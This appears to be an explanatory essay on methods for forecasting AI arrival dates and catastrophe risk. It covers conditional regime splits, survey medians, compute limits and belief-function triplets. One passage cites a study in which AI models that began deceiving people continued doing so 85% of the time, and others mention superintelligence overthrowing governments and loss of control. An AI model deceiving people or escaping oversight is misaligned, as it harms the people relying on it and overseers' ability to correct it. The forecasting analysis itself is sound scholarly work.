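| 25% to 50% quantile | 25% | 3.2 years | 8% |
| 50% to 75% quantile | 25% | 12.8 years | 2% |
| 75% to 95% quantile | 20% | 5.1 years | 4% |

The chance per year falls to 2% and then rises to 4%, which can't happen in a distribution with a single peak. A reader can therefore detect the second peak from just five numbers here, but only by calculating the chance per year.

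A short summary also has to allow for the possibility that the event never happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did happen, quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065.

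A forecaster who gave all those answers would put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%, so it would be an easy mistake to quote 2050 as the date by which the chance is 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would be some time in the late 2050s.

### From dates to severity

Outcomes also vary in severity, and an event question covers only one threshold. Two results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) show how much the probability depends on that threshold. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median expert's figure for 2050 was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and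 5% if it was rapid. A journalist who asked these experts for the chance of an "AI disaster" could get 62% or 1%. A distribution over severity would give the chance of exceeding every level of harm, while each event question gives one point on that distribution.

LEAP has also asked for something closer to a whole distribution, using the Technological Richter Scale. Nate Silver, who writes about forecasting, devised this scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. In the survey, the scale starts at Level 5, for inventions about as significant as a leading brand of windshield wipers. Panelists divide 100% among the levels that AI might reach by the end of 2040. The table shows the average answers from spring 2026, with the lower levels combined. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

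| AI's impact by 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below | Credit cards, at most | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10, epoch-defining | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

"Technology of the century" would be a fair one-line summary for either group, but it would leave out the 35% chance the experts give to something bigger. The higher levels matter a lot because the scale is roughly logarithmic. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' 11% on Level 10 would account for about four fifths of the expected impact.

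The mean level doesn't show this either. Among experts who had also answered in summer 2025, it rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. But a forecaster could move ten percentage points from Level 8 to Level 10 and twenty from Level 8 to Level 7, and the mean would stay the same even though the chance of an epoch-defining change had risen by ten points.

The scale measures impact of any kind, so Level 10 could be wonderful or terrible. People who have to pay for disasters need a distribution of losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of insurers pricing cover for catastrophes, AI companies assessing their own exposure, and governments that may end up compensating the public. A common insurance model combines frequency, the average number of loss events per year, with severity, a distribution over how much each event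 costs. The total loss in a period is the sum of the costs of the events that occur.

An insurer with $10 billion in reserve might cover two kinds of accident. One happens on average once in 10 years and costs $1 billion, and the other happens on average once in 1,000 years and costs $100 billion. Both have an average loss of $100 million a year. The insurer could pay for several accidents of the first kind, but one of the second kind would cost ten times its reserves and bankrupt it. To decide how much cover to sell, the insurer needs to know the chance that its losses will exceed its reserves, which it can't work out from either the average loss or the probability of an accident.

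There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate such a distribution, so Carpenter and colleagues look to American terrorism insurance for a precedent. The US government sends insurers detailed descriptions of imaginary attacks and asks what each would cost them. In one, a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta scatters radioactive cesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometers to the northeast. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write similar scenarios for AI and a separate group of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating this would gradually build up a distribution of losses, but only for disasters that somebody had imagined. Carpenter and colleagues accept that people can't assign probabilities to outcomes they can't list.

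### Where a full curve can mislead

A full curve gives a probability for every year, including years the forecaster never thought about. In the survey that Adamczewski reanalyzed, each respondent gave three points, and earlier analysts fitted a smooth curve to them. The curve had only two adjustable parameters, so it couldn't always pass through all three points, and the worst fits missed the 10% or 90% point. One respondent had given a 90% chance that something would happen within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

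Errors like this made little difference to the combined results, but the upper tail was still very sensitive to the wording of the question. The 20% date was 2031 when the survey asked about automating tasks and 2051 when it asked about occupations. The 80% date was 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations. Forecasters can avoid this kind of false precision by giving a single probability for all late dates. For example, Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term and puts 24% on all later terms together.

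Vague milestones are harder to deal with. Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from below and plan for, even though they can't say exactly when they have entered it. A reader objected that people would argue for years over whether AI was capable of taking over the world. Ord replied that with a crisp milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote workers, one would still have to forecast how its date relates to the date AI becomes dangerous, and that relationship might depend on whether the last few jobs legally require a human.

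Small changes in a definition can matter more than the shape of the forecast distribution. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. They conclude that differing definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement about timelines.

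The impact-scale question is too vague to ever resolve, as Murphy and colleagues state, so forecasters can't earn a better score by answering carefully. LEAP tried to make a related question about the speed of AI progress easier to score by asking what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Its report presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves until two readers pointed out the mistake, one of them titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

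Even with a clear milestone and a sensible tail, readers can't tell from a curve why it is wide. Sarma and colleagues complain that decision-makers learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a particular course of action would change that chance. They want forecasters to say how timelines would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. A full distribution has the same gap. Suppose that, in the date example, arrival comes around 2029 without an international treaty and around 2045 with one. A government that could secure the treaty could then delay arrival by about 16 years. Another forecaster might publish the same curve, with the same two dates and weights, because of doubts about whether today's technical methods will work. In that case, the treaty might make no difference.

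## The case for forecasts split by regime

Readers could tell these two forecasters apart if each published their regimes separately, since the regimes can't be recovered from the combined curve alone. Readers who want a single curve could still combine the regimes themselves.

### How the parts add up

The regimes have to cover every possibility without overlapping. If regime 1 has probability w₁, regime 2 has probability w₂, and so on, the overall probability of an event A is

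P(A) = w₁ × P(A | regime 1) + w₂ × P(A | regime 2) + …

where the upright bar means "given". This is the law of total probability, which also produced the 19% in the risk example. In the date example, the chance of arrival before 2040 is practically 100% in the early regime and 10.6% in the late one, so overall it is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10.6% = 55%.

A reader who gives the early regime only a 20% chance can reweight the forecaster's figures for each regime and get 28%, which they couldn't do from the overall 55% alone.

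A second formula shows how much of a forecast's width comes from not knowing the regime. The variance of a distribution is the square of its standard deviation. If each regime has its own mean μ₁, μ₂, … and standard deviation σ₁, σ₂, …, and μ is the overall mean, then

variance = [w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂² + …] + [w₁(μ₁ − μ)² + w₂(μ₂ − μ)² + …].

The first bracket is the average spread within the regimes, and the second is the spread between them. For the date example, this gives

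- within regimes: 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 4² = 8.5
- between regimes: 0.5 × (2029 − 2037)² + 0.5 × (2045 − 2037)² = 64

The total variance is 72.5, of which 64 (88%) comes from not knowing which regime is real. Finding out would reduce the standard deviation from about 8.5 years to either 1 year or 4.

The split can matter even when the curve has only one peak. In the earlier single-peak example, arrival is around 2030 without a slowdown and 2035 with one. The variance is 9 within the regimes and 6.25 between them, so about two fifths of the total variance comes from a policy decision that readers can't see in the curve.

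### A forecast that leaves out slowdowns

Until August 2026, readers of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, couldn't tell which regime its forecasts covered. Its supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. The group then decided that all its forecasts would describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it considered more informative than guessing how much development would slow down. The Daniel Kokotajlo forecast that Toby Ord divided into presidential terms predates this decision.

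The ambiguity also makes the group's record harder to interpret. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for one milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which they attributed to faster progress in AI programming. By August his median was November 2027. If an author had allowed for slowdowns in April but not in August, part of such a shift would come from answering a different question.

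In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a distribution for when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, assuming maximum speed. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| August 2026 forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
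| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters agree about the regime but differ by 40 years on the 90% quantile, so anyone who names a regime still needs to publish a distribution for it. Much of the difference comes from how far each trusts the group's computer model. For example, Halstead got a 70% chance of the milestone by January 2030 from the model, and cut this to 60% to allow for things the model might have missed.

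Each author's model forecast was itself a weighted mixture of three methods, which extrapolate the length of programming tasks AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift". Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the authors gave it the most weight. Kokotajlo put it at 2, meaning that AI had added 100% to programmers' normal speed. The added part was doubling every five months, and the milestone would come at an uplift of 20. To get from 1 to 19, the added part has to double about 4.2 times, which takes 21 months and leads to May 2028. (The full model, which also lets AI speed up AI research, gives earlier dates.)

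Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods and became somewhat more confident as a result. In the variance formula, the spread between methods was close to zero. But the methods all feed into the same model of AI progress and differ only in how they set the level of AI that the milestone requires. An error in the rest of the model would move all three dates together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate models would be.

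The group's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 followed an estimate of AI's effect on research speed that had been very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They again made their forecast conditional on no substantial slowdown, although the same post calls for one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

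A reader who wants the overall chance of expert-level AI before 2028 has to supply two more numbers. Suppose the reader gives a substantial slowdown in time a 30% chance and thinks it would cut the chance of arrival to 5%. The low end of the published range becomes

0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 5% = 26%,

and the high end becomes 47%. Every further ten points of belief in a slowdown takes three points off the lower figure and six off the upper one.

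The split also shows where two people disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the superhuman researcher a bit less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and adds that pacing or pausing development would delay it. Someone else might think arrival in 2027 is likely without a slowdown but expect governments to step in, and so reach the same overall figure. New evidence about AI research should change both forecasts, but a new treaty would matter far more to the second.

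The November post also uses a condition about the present. In one method, the group ran its model many times and kept only the runs that matched its reading of the new evidence, which was that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates came out later, because this implied slower growth since then. The February 2027 median assumes certainty about the 1.7 figure, so a reader who doubts it should mix in runs with other values.

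### When arrival is the condition

The wording of a survey can also hide a regime. The dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from the LEAP panel in spring 2026 apply only to the regime in which AGI arrives before 2100. A separate question asked how likely that regime is, and the median expert's answer was 80%.

| AGI arrives | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
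|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Removing the condition affects the later dates most. The 25% quantile moves from 2039 to around 2042, the median from 2050 to the late 2050s, and the 75% quantile from 2065 to the 2080s or later. The 90% quantile does not fall before 2100. The institute's heading for this result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and the condition appears only in the paragraph underneath.

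Even the overall column is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, the first expert on a panel of three might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The second might give 80% and 20%, and the third 95% and 90%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 30%. If the experts had ranked in the same order on both questions, 40% would have been right. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

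The LEAP result and the AI Futures forecasts also have different conditions. LEAP's dates include futures in which governments slow AI down but exclude those in which AGI never comes or comes after 2100. The AI Futures dates exclude government slowdowns but include futures in which AGI comes after 2100 or never. The 23-year gap between "2027" and "2050" therefore reflects different milestones, different regimes and six months of news, as well as any difference of opinion.

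### By 2030 or much later

Under the compute-limit argument in Benjamin Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), there are two possible regimes even if nobody makes a policy decision. AI has improved because companies have rapidly increased their computing power (compute) and research, and neither can keep growing at the same rate much beyond 2030. So either AI becomes good enough by about then to speed up its own development, or progress slows.

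*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, estimates how much growth in AI training compute could slow. Training compute has grown 3.55-fold a year, largely because companies keep spending more. On that trend, one training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which probably nobody would pay unless AI had become far more useful. Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

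*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, as revised by Todd for 80,000 Hours in October 2026, adds physical limits. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity, so their production can't grow for long by displacing phone chips. The only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines may be able to support just 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow by about half each year. Growth in research staff is limited too, since OpenAI went from about 300 employees to 3,000 in four years and can't repeat that increase many more times. If growth in compute and staff slows sharply, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven. Very large AI revenues might pay for a way around some of these limits.

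In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site, Dwarkesh Patel summed up the argument as "this decade or bust", then immediately softened "bust" to a lower chance per year. To illustrate, suppose the chance of AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, is 10% a year from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030 and 3% a year after that. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 41%, and the median is mid-2036. If 2031 begins without AGI, the median moves to late 2053. The forecaster has learned that the world is in the slower regime, without changing any belief about how AI works.

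Patel's view of which regime is likelier has since changed. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, mainly because AI is automating AI research. One piece of evidence is Anthropic's report that its AI, Claude, led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Automated research is the way out of the compute limit that Todd had described, in which AI begins doing the research before the supply of human researchers runs out.

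Todd also underestimated the pace of AI progress, forecasting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on a very hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026. AI had nearly solved the benchmark by September. In October, Todd gave a forecast that applied "absent a major pause", with a 40% chance of a fast scenario where transformative AI arrives in the next few years, 30% of a medium scenario where it arrives before 2036, and 30% of everything else, including a wait of decades.

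The "by 2030" half of the argument has become much stronger since 2025. The other half, that AGI becomes less likely each year once growth in compute slows, hasn't been tested yet, because the limits on that growth aren't expected to take effect until sometime between 2028 and 2032. Some forecasters still put most of their probability on later dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If such an explosion would bring full automation by then, 50% = 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × x, where x is the chance of full automation by 2040 without an early explosion. That makes x about 38%.

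Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that many people have applied the recent evidence to the wrong part of the forecast. Faster AI research makes a superhuman AI researcher more likely, but it is not evidence about the next step, from there to AI that beats experts in every field. People with long timelines have usually expected delays at that second step, for example because data from outside AI research is slow to collect. If a forecaster gives such a delay an 80% chance, and the new evidence raises their chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 from 20% to 60%, their chance of expert-level AI in every field that year rises from at most 4% to at most 12%. For a forecaster who expects no such delay, it could rise from 20% to 60%. Readers can't tell which of these views a forecaster holds if the forecaster publishes only a final date.

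### Choosing where to split

A conditional tree extends the same idea to several questions in a row. Forecasters start with the question they care about, such as whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and look for earlier events that would change their answer. The tree branches on the possible outcomes of each event. Forecasters estimate the probability of each branch and forecast the final question again, assuming that branch occurs. They then multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results to get the overall probability.

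A useful tree needs forks that are informative and resolve early, and the variance formula helps to judge how informative a fork is. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.154 for the 19% in the risk example. Learning whether the world is the dangerous one or the safer one would remove 0.087 of this on average. If learning whether a treaty gets signed would move the same 19% to either 30% or 8%, with equal probability, it would remove only 0.012. The first question is therefore about seven times as informative, but it might not be answered until it is too late to matter, whereas the treaty question could resolve next year.

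Some forecasters use broad scenarios instead of single events, so the Forecasting Research Institute has two figures for an AI catastrophe, one for slow progress and one for rapid progress. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030 under three paths of AI capabilities, which lead to modest, substantial or extreme change. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. Each figure assumes its path occurs, so a reader who wants a forecast of growth still has to decide how likely each path is.

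### Conditions that people can't check

Critics of split forecasts say the conditions are vague, and the forecasts from late 2026 support this criticism. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. That forecast and three others all exclude slowdowns, but the wording of the exclusion differs in each.

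| Forecast | Made in | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: dates for the Automated Coder | August 2026 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| 80,000 Hours: 40% for the fast scenario | October 2026 | No major pause |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano: 1 in 3 for superintelligence within a year | November 2026 | No slowing down at all |

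Suppose a new law made companies wait three months before using a new model to help build the next one. The first and last conditions would fail. The second would hold, because the law would hardly count as a major pause, and people could argue indefinitely about the third. A war over Taiwan that cut off the chip supply would raise the opposite problem, since it could delay AI by years without being deliberate.

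Forecasters could fix much of this by tying the condition to something observable, such as "no law or agreement in force before July 2027 delays a leading company's training run by more than six months". A condition that precise will miss some slowdowns, such as voluntary ones, but readers will at least know whether the forecast still applies.

Conditional forecasts also go unscored when their condition fails. If governments impose a long pause in early 2027, nobody will find out whether a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise have arrived that year. This weakens the incentive to forecast carefully and report honestly. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 60% and reports 90% adds 0.09 to their expected penalty if the condition holds. If the condition has only a 10% chance of holding, honest reporting still gives the lowest expected penalty, but exaggerating adds only 0.009.

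A good reason to publish a forecast for every regime is that exactly one regime will occur, and its forecast can then be scored, as can the probabilities given to the regimes. The AI Futures Project's headline forecasts cover only the world without a slowdown, so they will go unscored if a slowdown happens.

### A condition is not a cause

Conditional forecasts can mislead people even when the conditions are clear and the forecasts are accurate. Sarma and colleagues wanted forecasters to say how timelines would change under different policies. A forecast split by policy doesn't isolate that effect, because governments are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fast. The worlds with a slowdown therefore differ from the others in more than policy.

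Suppose AI technology is equally likely to be advancing quickly or slowly. Governments impose a slowdown in 60% of the quick cases and 10% of the slow ones. In the quick cases, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 80% without a slowdown and 40% with one. In the slow cases, it is 10% without a slowdown and 5% with one. The slowdown halves the chance in both cases. Yet the overall chance of AGI by 2030 is 35% with a slowdown and 32% without one, because most slowdowns happen in the quick cases. A minister who read only those two figures would conclude that slowing AI down has no effect or makes AGI by 2030 slightly more likely.

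The forecaster can prevent this by splitting the forecast by both the speed of the technology and the policy. Alternatively, the forecaster can ask what would happen if a government chose its policy by tossing a coin, which removes the link between the policy and the state of the technology. The minister can learn the effect of the policy from either kind of question, but both are harder to answer than "what if there is a slowdown?", and nobody can score the coin-toss question unless a government actually chooses that way.

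### Where the weights come from

The choice of regimes, which critics also call arbitrary, doesn't change a consistent forecaster's overall probability. Someone who believes 19% should still reach 19% whether they split the future by treaties, by technical difficulty or by who wins the next election. If the regimes are poorly chosen, the forecasts for them will differ little, and readers will learn little from the split.

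The weights are a more serious problem. An older review by the research group Epoch AI, mostly of forecasts from 2022 or before, collected five models of when transformative AI would arrive and asked staff how much they trusted each one. The model with the earliest dates gave a 47% chance by 2050, and the next most trusted gave 11%. One respondent put 83% of the weight on the first model, while another put 42% on it and 50% on the second. Across all five models, the first respondent's weights give about a 40% chance by 2050, and the second's give about 26%. Epoch AI warned that the combined dates depended heavily on such judgments, and even more on the method of combining them.

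Supporters of split forecasts can point out that a single curve contains the same judgments but hides them. Showing the weights doesn't make them any better, though. Todd says that the probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Moving 25 points from the fast scenario to the last group would put the median date after 2036, while moving them the other way would put it in the next few years.

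## The case against precise probabilities

If a forecaster's weights can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, stating them precisely may be a mistake. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts on AI catastrophe to report how much they don't know alongside any probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities.

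### Randomness and ignorance

Lohn separates two sources of uncertainty. Randomness means not knowing which face of a die will come up, and ignorance means not knowing what is written on the faces. Most real questions mix the two. Suppose someone is about to roll a six-sided die and has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Three similar questions about the roll have different answers:

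- How strong is the evidence for a star? One side in six certainly has a star, so the answer is 1/6, or 17%. This is the "belief".
- Could a star come up? Two sides are certainly blank, but the other four could all have stars, so the answer is 4/6, or 67%. This is the "plausibility".
- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable guess is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility, here 3/6, measures the person's ignorance. If the person looked at the other three sides, the gap would close and all three answers would be the same.

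The terms "belief" and "plausibility" come from the theory of belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, which dates from the 1960s and 1970s. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard. The testimony justifies an 80% belief in Mustard's guilt but not a 20% belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness gives the jury no information either way. The plausibility of guilt is therefore still 100%.

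Lohn cites a study in which AI models that had started deceiving people continued to do so 85% of the time. That figure describes randomness in a test, but experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive anyone outside the test or how society would respond.

### What a 25% risk can mean

Lohn suggests replacing a single probability with three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. C and N are the expert's answers to the two extra questions for policymakers, one about the evidence for a catastrophe and the other about the evidence against it.

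An expert who puts the risk at 25% might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], which leaves no room for ignorance and makes catastrophe fairly implausible. The same estimate might instead reflect [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost no evidence in either direction and a plausibility of 99.7%. Experts seem to use numbers in the second way. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% risk of doom can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

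Lohn then shows that the two groups of forecasters who put the risk at 25% and 0.1% could have the same belief in catastrophe.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (C) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe (N) | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance (I) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Plausibility of catastrophe (C + I) | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |
| Probability, as C/(C + N) | 0.1% | 25% |

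If these were their real triplets, the groups would agree about the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn says only that this is mathematically possible. The groups' reasons suggest that their beliefs do differ, since the concerned group pointed to cases where a more intelligent species wiped out a less intelligent one, and the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

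### The conversion matters

The last row of the table uses the formula C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance and compares only the two certainties. *The intersection probability* (2022) calls this kind of conversion "relative belief" and describes two alternatives. One divides the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The other, "relative plausibility", compares the plausibilities of the two outcomes.

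| Conversion | Formula | Die | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative belief | C/(C + N) | 33% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Equal split | C + I/2 | 42% | 25% | 50% |
| Relative plausibility | (C + I)/(1 + I) | 44% | 33% | 50% |

Only the first formula turns these triplets into probabilities that differ 250-fold. Under the equal split, they differ by a factor of two. The groups could still share a belief of 0.0005 under the equal split, but the sceptics' triplet would have to be [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001], which would make them almost certain that there will be no catastrophe instead of admittedly half ignorant.

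Relative belief has some odd consequences. When ignorance is high, tiny changes in the evidence can greatly change the probability. If the concerned group's certainty of catastrophe rose from 0.0005 to 0.0015, its probability would jump from 25% to 50%. When there is no evidence on one side, the formula ignores how weak the evidence is on the other. The witness who is 80% reliable gives a triplet of [0.8, 0, 0.2], which converts to a 100% probability of guilt, even though Lohn says there is no basis for deciding how far above 80% the probability lies. A witness who is 1% reliable would also give 100%.

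The equal split gives 90% for the witness, which seems more sensible, but the result depends on how many outcomes people list. If the forecasters divide catastrophe into accidents and deliberate misuse, there are three outcomes, and two thirds of the unassigned probability goes to catastrophe. The concerned group's probability of catastrophe then rises from 50% to 67% without any new evidence.

Smets (2005) argues that the equal split is unavoidable for anyone who accepts expected utility theory, under which people choose the option with the best probability-weighted average result. The argument requires that converting triplets to probabilities and then averaging give the same result as averaging the triplets and then converting. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether someone receives the sceptics' evidence or the concerned group's. Under relative belief, their probability after the toss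 will be 0.1% or 25%, which averages 12.6%, but averaging the two triplets before the toss and then converting gives 0.2%. The equal split gives 37.5% both ways.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to bet with C/(C + N). It matters less for Lohn, whose main aim is to communicate risk, but an analyst still has to get the triplet from the expert rather than infer it from a published probability.

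### Combining two experts

Policymakers usually hear from several experts, so Lohn also shows how to combine triplets. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and both put all their remaining weight on no catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the weights gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's weight is on catastrophe and the other's is on no catastrophe.

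Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other weights by 0.71 so that they sum to one, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Belief is low under both rules, but plausibility is 32% under Yager's and 4.2% under Dempster's.

If the experts' remaining weight is ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], and the result is very different. There is no conflict, and the only weight not on catastrophe is the 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 where both experts are ignorant. Belief in catastrophe rises to 32%, higher than either expert's own figure, because each has independently found some evidence for catastrophe and neither has found any against it.

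In a third version, the experts are again certain about everything, but the analyst considers each of them only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

| Remaining weight | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
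| Certainty, with 30% reliability | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty, with 30% reliability | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Most of the variation in belief comes from not knowing what the experts meant by 15% and 20%. Asking them about the evidence against catastrophe would resolve that, but it wouldn't settle which rule to use. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging instead. In the third version, this gives a belief of 5.2%, which is between the two experts' discounted figures.

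Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when conflict is high. In a well-known example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumor. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis they both allow, so Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict, makes it 100% certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule would assign 99.99% of the weight to ignorance.

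Lohn calls the variety of rules and their strange results an important shortcoming, and concedes that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. Experts might judge belief and plausibility less well than probability, because forecasters have had more practice with probabilities. But they might judge them better if a source's reliability is easier to assess than the truth of its claim.

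Lohn considers probability distributions better than single numbers but still inadequate, for two reasons. Analysts often give them a shape, such as a bell curve, that the evidence doesn't justify, and the probabilities of all the outcomes anyone has thought of must add up to one. The first objection applies mainly to careless distributions, since a forecaster can put 24% on "later" without drawing a curve through it. The second is stronger. In the risk example, the forecaster has to divide 100% between the dangerous world and the safer one, even if the evidence barely bears on which is real.

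Risk analysts can show ignorance with ordinary probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes methods ranging from identifying the worst case to producing a family of risk curves, each showing the chance of different levels of harm, with the analyst's confidence in each curve. But that confidence is also a probability, so someone who can't justify a 25 to 75 split between two worlds will have the same trouble justifying how confident they are in each curve.

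### Whether the numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways to justify a probability of AI extinction to a sceptic and reject all of them. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability has to explain it, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race. It owes that explanation especially to those the restrictions burden, such as companies that want to release their AI models openly.

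One basis for estimating a probability is past experience. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed as reference classes the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps answer the central questions of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

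A reliable model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable model for AI. Some models estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but they don't address loss of control.

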